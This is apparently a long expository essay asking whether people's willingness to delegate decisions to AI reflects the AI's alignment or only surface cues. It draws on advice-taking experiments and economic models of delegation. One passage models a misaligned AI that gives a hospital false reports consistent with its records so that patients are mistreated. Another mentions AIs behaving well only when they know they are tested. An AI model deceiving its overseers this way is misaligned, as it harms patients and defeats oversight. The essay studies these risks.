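# Does willingness to delegate to an AI track its alignment or only its surface similarity?

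## Delegation, advice and alignment: what is measured

To delegate a decision is to let someone or something else make it. People delegate to surgeons and fund managers, and now also to AI systems that answer their messages or screen their job applicants. The person who hands over the decision is the delegator, and the human or AI that makes it is the delegate. Researchers often ask people which delegate they would trust. When people say they would trust an AI, this can look like evidence that the AI is well aligned, meaning roughly that its choices serve what the delegator cares about. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the question measured.

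Suppose a physician reads two unsigned treatment plans for a 24-year-old woman with an hour of palpitations, a regular pulse of 194 and badly controlled asthma. One author gives adenosine, the usual first drug for this kind of racing heart. The other also starts from adenosine but, because of the asthma, checks a cardiology guideline, finds that adenosine can set off a dangerous spasm of the airways in such patients, and gives verapamil instead. Asked which author she would let decide for her patients, the physician picks the one who chose verapamil. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this patient as a worked example and reports asking three real physicians a similar question: "which model's clinical decisions am I willing to adopt?"

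The physician's answer could have several explanations. She may have checked the pharmacology and seen that verapamil was right. She may have recognised an author who worries about the same things she does. She may have liked the plan because it cited a guideline, whether or not the guideline was relevant. Or she may have meant "let decide" only as "this one is better", and would refuse if asked to authorise that author to prescribe unsupervised. These explanations lead to quite different expectations about the next patient.

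### Liking, taking advice, saying and doing

Liking an answer commits a reader to very little, since she only rates it as clear or thorough or ranks it above another. Rankings are also relative. The physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues had to rank three outputs in strict order, so one output came first in every case, even if all three were wrong.

People who take advice change their own judgment but still make the decision themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes three ways to measure this: whether people accept or reject the advice, how often they switch from their first answer to the adviser's, and how far they shift on a continuous scale. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each completed 16 rounds with a language model's help, producing 736 paired decisions.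 The invitations did not disclose that the model was wrong on some questions, so the researchers could see how physicians responded to both good and bad advice.

Stated willingness to delegate is what people say, in a survey or a hypothetical choice, about letting someone or something else decide for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) is one such survey, covering tasks in nine domains of work and everyday life. Participants were more willing to automate communication and travel than anything to do with their mental or physical health. Respondents to such a survey do not hand over any decisions, and a wrong answer has no consequences for them.

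In actual delegation, the other party decides and the delegator lives with the result. Both delegating and taking advice count as reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. They note that a person may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with her, while another may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. By that standard, the "behavioral trust" in the study by Yan and colleagues is a stated intention, since nobody used those rankings to treat a patient.

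These distinctions matter because the four responses do not seem to move together. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people get to know three AI advisers, then asked which one, if any, they would consult on a new task, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. Participants answered "none of them" 12% of the time for consulting, 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. Consulting and acting covered the same six situations, such as an apology or the screening of job candidates, so the 26-point difference comes from the adviser's role, not the task. Drafting used other situations, so its figure is harder to compare. All three figures measure stated willingness, since participants did not actually authorise an adviser to do anything.

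The adviser people choose can also differ from the one whose advice they use. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that people cling to their intuitive judgments even when they admit that another judgment is more likely to be right, so they may endorse an adviser and then ignore the advice. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that two groups of studies may have reached opposite conclusions about algorithmic forecasts because one group asked for preferences and the other measured advice-taking. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that preferences from surveys and hypothetical scenarios may not match people's real-time decisions.

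### Alignment is not accuracy

From here on, alignment means how far a delegate's choices serve the delegator's considered aims and values, including in cases the delegator has not seen. Accuracy means how often a delegate is right about facts. A delegate that misreads a scan and orders a needless operation has failed on accuracy. Its alignment depends on what it would have chosen if it had read the scan correctly.

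The word "considered" is there because people's immediate wants are an unreliable target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes following a person's instructions from doing what the person intends, and both from serving the person's preferences or values. Literal obedience goes wrong in familiar ways, and even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that the preferences people reveal by clicking and choosing may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what they have got used to). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that people build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as a proxy for these but are not themselves the target. A preference for one delegate over another may likewise be a good or poor proxy for the person's values, norms and reasons.

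The clause about unseen cases matters because delegation always includes decisions the delegator hasn't checked. If the physician inspected every plan before it reached a patient, she would be taking advice. Once she stops inspecting them, she is relying on a prediction of how their author will handle patients neither of them has met.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures alignment and capability separately. It illustrates the difference with self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. One car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic route. It is pursuing something the passenger does not want, not misjudging the roads. Another car has the right aim but cannot calculate the best route, and takes the beachfront road when the motorway would have served its passenger better. The alignment score is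 one minus half the distance between the two parties' preferences, once both are in a common form, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. The capability score, which covers more than accuracy, is the share of the gap between the agent's worst and best available results that the agent closes, judged by its own goals. Sourbut and colleagues require that the two scores can occur in any combination.

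In medicine, accuracy and shared values are harder to separate, since most clinical questions mix fact and value. The palpitations case is nearly all fact. Any physician who wants the patient to live and knows about the asthma will avoid adenosine, so a preference for the verapamil plan is good evidence of accuracy but almost no evidence of shared values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 dilemmas that depend on values. Each offers two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against the patient's will or allowing a discharge. Choosing between them requires favouring some values over others, among them the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same option. A delegate's choices in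 such cases reveal its priorities, so comparing them with a physician's own choices gives a measure of alignment that doesn't depend on which delegate the physician prefers.

Even a perfectly rational delegator would not choose on alignment alone. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, observe that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Suppose an adviser earns 8% a year and keeps 2 points of it, while the client alone would earn 4%. She does well to hire him even though their interests conflict over fees. In the paper's framework, the decision to delegate depends on the delegate's alignment, accuracy and reach (the range of options open to it). They prove that handing over every possible decision is rational only with near-perfect alignment, but that handing over one kind of decision can be rational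 despite considerable misalignment. Most survey questions concern one kind of decision, so a "yes" is weak evidence of alignment even from a respondent who has thought it through.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Much of what researchers know about reliance comes from a simple laboratory design. A participant, the judge, estimates some unknown quantity, then sees an estimate from an adviser, then gives a final estimate. The usual score is the weight of advice:

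weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first guesses 40, the adviser says 60, and the judge settles on 46. The judge has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.3. The final answer is a weighted average of the advice and the first guess, 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

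In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again, with a raffle ticket as the reward for accuracy. In such studies, people typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's.

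The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists. The measure therefore leaves out cases where the advice matches a judge's first estimate. Such a match may make the judge much more confident, and confidence is part of what makes people stop checking. Advice close to the first estimate also causes problems. For example, a first estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final answer of 61 give a weight of 2. Judges who move away from the advice get negative weights. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which limits the effect of extreme values but gives judges who moved away from the advice the same weight as those who ignored it.

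Rosbach and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids out-of-range values by using absolute distances. It divides the size of the judge's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance between her final estimate and the advice. The result stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether she moved toward the advice or away from it. A judge who starts at 40, hears 60 and retreats to 34 has a weight of advice of −0.3, but the variant gives her about 0.19, the same score as if she had moved slightly toward the advice.

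These choices can change which adviser seems to have the most influence. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), one calculation pools all rounds and gives weights of 0.65 for an "enterprise" AI and 0.55 each for a personal AI and a human expert. Another drops rounds where the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart, clips the rest and averages person by person. The human expert then has the highest weight, at 0.44, followed by the personal AI at 0.41 and the enterprise AI at 0.38. Pooling gives more weight to rounds with large gaps between the advice and first forecast. The pooled estimates for the enterprise AI and the human expert had wide, overlapping margins of error, so neither ranking is very certain.

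Averages also hide how individuals respond to advice. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a mixture of the three responses in its title. A mean weight of 0.3 may come from ten people who each moved three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopted it outright and seven who ignored it. The difference matters for the study of delegation because the three adopters more or less let the adviser decide.

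Nor is a low weight necessarily a mistake. If judge and adviser make independent errors with no systematic bias, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

A judge who is as accurate as her adviser should move halfway toward the advice, a weight of 0.5. A judge whose error variance is three times the adviser's should move 75% of the way. The judge who went from 40 to 46 moved the right amount if the adviser's error variance was about 2.3 times her own. We can't tell whether a judge who moves only a little is being stubborn or sensible unless we know how accurate both parties are.

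For this reason Raees and Papangelis want studies to score reliance case by case against the correct answer. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and reliance is appropriate when people can tell the two apart and act accordingly. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this method with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without an AI. They found that experts changed a correct first assessment to a wrong one under the AI's influence at a rate of about 7%.

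A more serious limit for studying alignment is that the judge and the adviser in a weight-guessing task both want the right number. A high weight of advice therefore mostly reflects how accurate the judge believes the adviser to be. The experiment measures deference on facts very well, but it was not designed to show whether people can recognise a delegate that shares their aims.

### What blinding takes away

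In a blinded rating, people judge answers without knowing who or what wrote them, so that their prejudices about the source don't affect the rating. The physician in the opening case cannot favour a plan because a colleague wrote it, or mark it down because a machine did, unless she guesses who wrote it.

Blinding hides the names of the sources but leaves everything else on the page. Raters still see the decision itself, which the researcher hopes they are judging, along with the answer's length, fluency, apparent confidence and familiarity of style. These other features are surface cues when they can vary while the quality of the decision stays the same. Some cues also reveal the source. Yan and colleagues had physicians compare reasoning from two versions of the same model, only one of which could use tools such as literature search. The names were hidden, but the record of searches stayed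 visible, so the physicians could still see the most obvious difference between the two. Whether a visible search is a surface cue depends on the case. For the woman with asthma, the search changed the drug, but the same search shown beside an unchanged plan would be only a surface cue.

Logg and colleagues instead varied only the stated source of the advice. All participants saw the same estimate, 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, so any difference in how much they relied on it had to come from the label. They relied on it more when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Relabelling isolates the effect of the source and blinding removes it, but neither separates substance from style. Separating them requires writing the same decision in two styles, or two decisions in the same style.

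Blinding also hides the author's track record and who is accountable if a plan goes wrong, both of which a sensible delegator would want to know. A blinded rater's choice between two texts therefore differs from a hospital's decision about whom to let prescribe.

### What it would mean to track alignment

Preferences track alignment if they rise with alignment when the researcher holds surface cues fixed, and do not rise with surface cues when the researcher holds alignment fixed. A rater who rewards both shared aims and good prose meets the first condition but not the second, and her preferences will mislead when a well-spoken delegate has the wrong aims. The researcher also has to hold accuracy fixed in both comparisons, or the verapamil problem returns.

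To test the physician, a researcher might first measure her priorities by an independent standard, then present a dying patient for whom palliative and aggressive treatment are both medically defensible. The physician would read two plans of equal length and tone that differ only in which values they put first, and the researcher would see whether she picked the author who shared her priorities. The researcher would then give her the same recommendation in a plain version and a polished one, to see whether the polish affected her response.

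Park and colleagues come close to measuring the first half of this. They measured each participant's values with a 21-item questionnaire and built three advisers to fit. All three argued confidently for their recommendations on eight everyday dilemmas. One matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, and each of the others matched in only one of the two. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the full match 31% of the time. They most often picked the adviser that argued from their values to the opposite recommendation (40%). This looks like a failure to track alignment, with two qualifications. People may want an adviser to challenge them in a way they would not want from a delegate, and the preference did weaken when the same participants considered giving the advisers tasks. The study also defined the "aligned" decision as the one the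 questionnaire scores favoured, which need not be the one the participant would have made.

There are three main views of what preferences between delegates express:

- **Shared aims.** People can tell, at least roughly, which delegates want what they want, and they prefer to hand decisions to those, so their preferences should pass both halves of the test.
- **Appearance.** People infer good aims from surface cues or simply assume them, as when they expect an AI to choose as they would themselves (self-projection) or as the average person would (anthropomorphic projection), two habits documented in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025).
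- **Machines and control.** Answers mostly reflect how people feel about algorithms, whether they prefer a human who does no better (algorithm aversion) or give the same advice more weight when it comes with an algorithm's label (algorithm appreciation), and how much say they will give up for a better outcome, the trade at the centre of *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025).

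## The view that people delegate to those who share their aims

Economists have asked since the 1970s when someone should hand a decision to a person who knows more but wants something slightly different. In most of their models, a sensible delegator prefers delegates who share her aims, and gives them more freedom the closer their aims are to hers. The models describe what would be rational, so they can't show that real people behave this way. But if people are roughly sensible about delegation, their preferences among delegates should be some evidence of alignment.

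### Handing over more as the bias shrinks

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984. In it, a delegator has to choose an action but doesn't know the facts that determine the best one. The delegate knows those facts but has different preferences. Silva (2022) explains that the delegator does best by picking a set of permitted options and letting the delegate choose among them. This lets her use part of what the delegate knows while ruling out the choices that would hurt her most.

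Suppose a head teacher has to set the budget for a new school library. The right amount could be anything from £0 to £100,000, all equally likely as far as she knows, and her loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. The librarian knows the right amount but always wants to spend £10,000 more. Her best rule is to let him spend whatever he likes up to £90,000. He then hits the limit whenever the right amount is above £80,000. The right amount averages £90,000 in those cases, so the limit is what she would choose herself if she knew only that the right amount was above £80,000. If he wanted £30,000 more than the right amount, the best limit would fall to £70,000. If he wanted £50,000 more, the best limit would be £50,000, and he would always spend exactly that, which is the budget she would have set without him.

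The head teacher could also keep the decision and ask the librarian what he knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compared these two arrangements and found that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. The head teacher knows that a librarian who wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate, so she won't believe exact figures from him. She loses more from the missing information than she would from his modest overspending. The paper also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the delegator worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

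In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). A boss who could overrule her subordinate will often approve his proposal anyway, because he is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart. Aghion and Tirole measure agreement by "congruence", the share of her best possible profit that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favorite project.

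Suppose the boss's favourite project would earn her 100, and congruence is 0.9, so her subordinate's favourite would earn her 90 on average. She learns the facts half the time, and he learns them 60% of the time. If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her own favourite when informed and otherwise approves his if he is informed, for an expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 90 = 77. If she gives the right away, he picks his favourite when informed and otherwise takes her suggestion. He also has more reason to investigate, because she can no longer overrule him. If he now learns the facts 80% of the time, she can expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 82, so she should give the right away. With congruence of only 0.5, the same calculation gives 65 for keeping the right and 50 for giving it away.

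The ally principle in political science says that people prefer to delegate to whoever has the aims closest to their own. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) finds a version of it in a model where an algorithm supplies information, and the delegator's payoff never falls when the agent becomes more aligned. But *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the principle can fail for small changes in an intermediate bias when only finitely many situations can arise. *Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) shows that a delegator can gain from some bias when the delegate has to be encouraged to learn the facts. Neither exception gives a delegator reason to seek out someone with very different aims.

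Some evidence also suggests that people delegate to those who share their aims when they know how well aligned a delegate is. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, assigned 466 participants in Amsterdam to be managers or workers. Each pair had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker could see which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, while the worker's best project paid the worker 120 and the manager 10. Managers knew the chance that both would want the same project, which was 75%, 60% or 40% depending on the session.

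Managers who had to delegate could still limit which projects the worker could choose. They allowed all three projects in 66% of cases when the chance of agreement was 75%, but in only 14% when it was 60% and 13% when it was 40%. This roughly matches the theory, in which full freedom earns a manager the most only when the chance of agreement is above 70%.

Later, managers could either delegate or hear a message from the worker and decide themselves. As alignment fell, they delegated in 37%, 35% and 29% of cases, a decline that could be chance (p = 0.17). The model had predicted no steady trend, because a manager who trusts a worker less can delegate with tighter limits. But delegation with all three projects open fell from 29% of all choices to 3% and then 1%. A survey would have had to ask these managers how much freedom they would give the worker, because asking only whether they would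 delegate would have shown almost no sign that alignment mattered to them.

### Power of attorney over every decision

Philosophers have studied a more demanding kind of delegation. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) examine deference to an expert who may be unsure of their own reliability. They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to give them power of attorney, meaning that for any decision, you expect to do at least as well by relying on their opinions as on your own.

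They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs that they call total trust. For example, a house buyer totally trusts a surveyor if learning that the surveyor's estimate of the house's value is at least £300,000 would bring her own estimate to at least £300,000, and if the same holds for every other figure and every other uncertain quantity.

To see why she needs total trust, suppose it fails because she would value the house at only £280,000 on learning that the surveyor's estimate is at least £300,000. Now someone offers her a choice between the house and slightly less than £300,000 in cash. The surveyor would take the house whenever his estimate was £300,000 or more, and in those cases she expects to end up nearly £20,000 worse off than with the cash. She would rather take the cash herself, so she would not hand over this decision. The other half of the proof shows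 that if total trust holds, there is no decision she would refuse to hand over.

Dorst and colleagues show that total trust in an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure. You can have this trust without copying the expert's opinions. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an adviser who is overconfident when she says she is 75% sure. Letting her choose is still at least as good in expectation as choosing for yourself, whatever the payoffs.

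Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with an example with two possible states of the world. In medical terms, a patient has infection A or infection B, and the physician thinks they are equally likely. Each of two drugs is worth 1 to a patient with the matching infection and −1 to a patient with the other. If the physician decides alone, either drug has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

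She could instead delegate to a system that gives the patient's actual condition the higher probability. If the patient has A, the system gives A a probability of 0.8. If the patient has B, it gives B a probability of 0.9. In the first case, the system calculates an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for drug A and −0.6 for drug B, so it chooses drug A. In the second, it calculates 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for drug B and −0.8 for drug A, so it chooses drug B. The physician doesn't know which drug the system will choose, but she knows it will be the right one, so delegating has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0 for deciding alone.

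In a matching example, Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert", who gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever state is false. This delegate would choose the wrong drug every time, for a payoff of −1. So would a system that had the accurate beliefs of the first example but wanted the patient to get worse. The physician should refuse both, and an observer couldn't tell from her refusal whether the problem was bad beliefs or bad aims.

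The theorem of Dorst and colleagues assumes that expert and delegator want the same things. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and let the delegator be unsure what the delegate believes and wants. She should be willing to hand over every decision only if each kind of delegate she might be facing would prefer one act to another whenever she would strictly prefer it if she knew exactly what that delegate believes and wants.

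The proof starts from a single disagreement between a person and one possible kind of delegate. Suppose that kind of delegate would choose the second of two acts, but the person would choose the first if she knew she faced that kind. Then there is a decision in which the choice between the two options matters only if she faces that kind of delegate, and she expects to lose by delegating it. The argument assumes that the set of possible acts is rich enough for such a decision to exist, and that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and preferences.

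The best theoretical support for the shared-aims view is that a rational person who would let an AI make every kind of decision must believe that its beliefs and values together would lead to choices she would endorse. This support is much weaker when she would delegate only one kind of decision.

### One kind of decision at a time

Most deference is limited in scope. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Even within one subject, delegating can make sense when the delegator and the delegate disagree.

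Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show this. A ticket pays £1 if it rains, and the delegator thinks rain is 50% likely. Her delegate is far too cautious, giving rain a 60% chance when it is certain and a 40% chance when it is certain not to happen. If the ticket costs 50p, the delegate buys only when it will rain, so she can expect to gain 25p by delegating and nothing by betting on her own. If the ticket costs 90p, the delegate never buys, even when it puts the chance of rain at 60%. If she heard that figure, she would know that rain was coming and want the ticket. But she wouldn't have bought at 90p on her own either, so she loses nothing by delegating. At every price she does at least as well by delegating, although she and the delegate sometimes disagree about whether to buy.

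The disagreement here is about beliefs. A simple formula shows what happens when the delegate also wants something different. Suppose a delegate's choice misses the delegator's ideal by a constant bias plus a random error that averages zero. If her loss is the square of the miss, then on average

expected loss = bias² + error variance

Suppose a retired woman needs to decide how much of her savings to withdraw each year. Her own estimates are unbiased, but their error variance is 4 when amounts are measured in thousands of pounds. Her nephew wants exactly what she wants but is only slightly better at the sums. A professional adviser is very accurate, but his fee depends on how much money stays invested, so he always sets the figure £1,000 too low.

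| Who decides | Bias² | Error variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Her nephew | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The professional adviser | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

She should choose the professional, even though he is the less aligned of the two delegates. He is a better choice than her nephew until his bias reaches about £1,580, and a better choice than deciding alone until it reaches about £1,870. An observer who knew both error variances could infer from her choice that she believes the professional's bias is below £1,580. Without the variances, the observer could not infer any limit on the bias, since she might think her nephew is very bad at arithmetic. If the two delegates were equally accurate, the variances would cancel out and she would choose whichever she thought less biased.

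Access to more options can also outweigh alignment. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff is zero or more. Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to those three and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. If each is given one of their own boxes at random, Alice can expect about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Even if Bob kept a fee of 1, so that their interests no longer matched exactly, Alice would gain by letting him act for her.

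Alice should delegate even to someone trying to harm her if that person's worst option is better for her than her own best option. But a wider range of options can count against a delegate, since some may be far worse for Alice than any she has.

### When the delegate's aims are unknown

The head teacher knew how much the librarian wanted to overspend. Herrmann and colleagues call this kind of assumption unrealistic for AI systems, since builders and users are unsure how well aligned the systems are. According to *Accept or Reject*, the economist Marco Ottaviani found in 2000 that delegation loses its advantage over asking for a report when the delegator is unsure of the delegate's bias.

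A delegator can choose rules that make the delegate's aims matter less. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) looks for the rules that best protect the delegator against the worst preferences a delegate might have. Under these rules, which can be as simple as a quota or a budget, every type of delegate acts as if it shared the delegator's preferences. For example, a lenient and a strict admissions officer who must each admit exactly ten of fifty applicants may well pick the same ten. Someone willing to delegate under such a quota may trust the quota more than the officer.

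*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) applies the problem to AI. Suppose a hospital knows from its records that 40 of every 100 patients need a risky treatment, but doesn't know which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and not treating is worth 0. Without help, the hospital should treat nobody. But it can show an AI another attribute of the patients and ask how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. It then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need it.

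The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or misaligned and wants to do as much damage as possible. A misaligned AI's figures must still match the hospital's records, or the hospital would catch it. Suppose the attribute divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and the 40 are exactly those who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital gains 40. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the group of 40 needs treatment and that two thirds of the group of 60 do. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the figures match the records. The hospital then treats 60 people who don't need treatment and loses 60.

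The hospital can limit the damage by showing the AI an attribute that picks out fewer patients. If the attribute picks out just under 20, a misaligned AI can get those patients mistreated, but not the other 80 or so. To get the others mistreated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40 patients, which the records rule out.

The best policy depends on how much weight the hospital gives to the misaligned case, which one can read as the probability that the AI is misaligned:

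| Policy | Best case, AI aligned | Worst case, AI misaligned | Best policy when the weight on misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an attribute that picks out 40 patients | +40 | −60 | below 1/3 |
| Show an attribute that picks out just under 20 | about +20 | about −20 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Show the AI nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

Both cases assume that the attribute predicts need perfectly, so a real aligned AI would usually deliver less than the table shows. The model still supports the shared-aims view in one important way, because the hospital gives the AI more influence when it thinks the AI is more likely to be aligned. But the influence changes in steps. A hospital that puts the chance of misalignment at 5% adopts the same policy as one that puts it at 30%, and a hospital that puts it at 55% adopts the same policy as one that puts it at 95%. Their decisions would therefore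 show only roughly how likely they think the AI is to be aligned.

In groups where fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the hospital has no middle policy and switches from full trust to none at 1/2. When few patients need treatment, the hospital can also control the risk by choosing the size of the group it lets the AI single out. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% from the other 99%, a misaligned AI can get at most 1% of patients mistreated. A hospital might allow this even if it had serious doubts about the AI, because the possible harm is so small.

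### The beliefs behind the choice

All of these models start from what the delegator believes. The head teacher knows the librarian's bias, the physician knows that the system's opinions lean towards the truth, and the hospital has assigned a probability to the AI being misaligned. A rational delegator therefore responds to alignment as she perceives it, so her preferences track actual alignment only if her beliefs about the delegate are roughly correct.

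The retired woman believes that her adviser sets her withdrawals £1,000 too low. If he really sets them £3,000 too low, her expected loss is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, more than twice what it would be if she decided alone. She was right to choose him given what she believed. In a survey, her answer would match that of a client who had judged her adviser correctly.

Experience can correct such mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues describe a delegator who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, sometimes delegates, and tracks the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better arrangement. If the retired woman could see each year what the right withdrawal would have been, she would notice the adviser's bias as a steady shortfall and his inaccuracy as scatter around it. But Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes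 rise. It also works poorly for decisions about values, where nobody finds out the right answer afterwards.

In the Amsterdam experiment, managers knew the chance of a conflict in advance and saw their payoff after every round. Survey respondents asked whether they would let an AI decide for them usually have neither piece of information. They have to judge the AI's aims from whatever they can see, including how much it resembles them, and *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* suggests that they often misjudge what an AI would choose.

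## The view that delegation rewards appearance

The shared-aims view needs delegators to have roughly correct beliefs about their delegates. On the appearance view they often don't, because nobody can look at a delegate's aims directly. The argument has four steps:

1. People who judge a delegate see its answers, not its aims.
2. Answers carry surface cues, such as a warm tone or neat formatting, that cost little to produce.
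3. People fill in what they can't see with assumptions.
4. So people can become more willing to delegate to a system while its alignment stays the same or gets worse.

### Seeing the answers but not the aims

The hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's model has an extreme form of this problem, because a false report can fit its records as well as a true one. The hospital would learn more by watching many decisions and checking how they turned out. Fudenberg and Liang mention a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to test an AI without revealing whether each task is real, so that it can't behave well only when it knows it is being tested. The claim that people see only answers is therefore close to true for a survey respondent who has read two or three of them, but much less true for someone who has checked hundreds of decisions.

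### Cheap cues and honest signals

A language model trained only to predict text doesn't sound like an adviser. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It wrote "George W." and continued with what looks like a dated news item about federal funds for religious organisations. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot partly by training it on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The book suggests that the best way to understand what RLHF does is to look at style. Its examples include a warmer, more supportive tone and the lists, line breaks and emojis of modern chatbots.

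A human adviser who writes three considerate paragraphs has spent some time on the client, but a chatbot can produce the same paragraphs in seconds, whether or not the advice is good.

One reply is that surface cues are often reliable signs of care or skill. A plumber who itemises every part in a quote has probably looked under the sink, because the list would be hard to write otherwise. Suppose 80% of careful plumbers itemise their quotes and 20% of careless ones do. A homeowner who thinks a plumber is equally likely to be careful or careless should raise her estimate that he is careful from 50% to 80% when she sees an itemised quote. But if software leads 95% of both kinds to itemise, her estimate should stay at 50%.

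A cue is informative, then, when a bad delegate would find it harder to produce than a good one. Some cues from AI systems pass this test. A citation the reader can look up, or a calculation she can repeat, is harder to fake than a kind tone. But these cues are mostly evidence of skill. A delegate with the wrong aims can be just as careful as one with the right aims, and it does more harm when it is. The reply therefore defends people's judgments about accuracy better than their judgments about alignment.

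### Filling the gap with oneself

The best evidence that people make assumptions about an AI's aims comes from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper by the economists Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia, revised in April 2026. The paper includes an experiment and a model of delegation.

In the model, the right choice depends on the problem and on the person's own tastes. Suppose Ruth has to decide how much to give to a charity. The right gift for a person of average generosity varies between charities with a standard deviation of £10. Ruth is unusually generous and would want to give any charity £15 more than the average person would. An AI that decides for her gives what the average person would want to give to that charity, plus or minus any bias of its own, without adjusting for Ruth's tastes.

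She can misjudge this AI in two ways, and the model has a number between 0 and 1 for each:

- **r** is how far she anticipates the AI's bias. At 1 she foresees all of it. At 0 she expects the AI to choose as the average person would, which is complete anthropomorphic projection.
- **ρ** (rho) is how far she projects herself onto the AI. At 0 she doesn't. At 1 she expects it to be exactly as generous as she is.

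If losses grow with the square of the error, and the AI's bias averages out to zero across problems, then

perceived loss from delegating = r² × average squared bias + (1 − ρ)² × type²

Here "type" is the distance between Ruth's tastes and the average person's. Setting r = 1 and ρ = 0 in the same expression gives the true loss, so any projection makes delegating look better than it is.

Ruth has two alternatives to delegating. She can research the charity, which takes effort but tells her the right amount. Or she can give her usual amount without looking into it, in which case her average loss is the variance of the problems. She delegates if

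perceived loss from delegating < the smaller of (cost of research, variance of the problems)

The full version of the model also allows for research that leaves some doubt, and adds the loss from that doubt to the cost of research.

In units of £10, Ruth's type is 1.5 and the variance of the problems is 1. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and the AI has no bias. Ruth expects it to share 40% of her extra generosity, so she thinks its gifts will be £9 too small for her, when they will actually be £15 too small.

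| Option | Loss Ruth expects | True loss |
|---|---|---|
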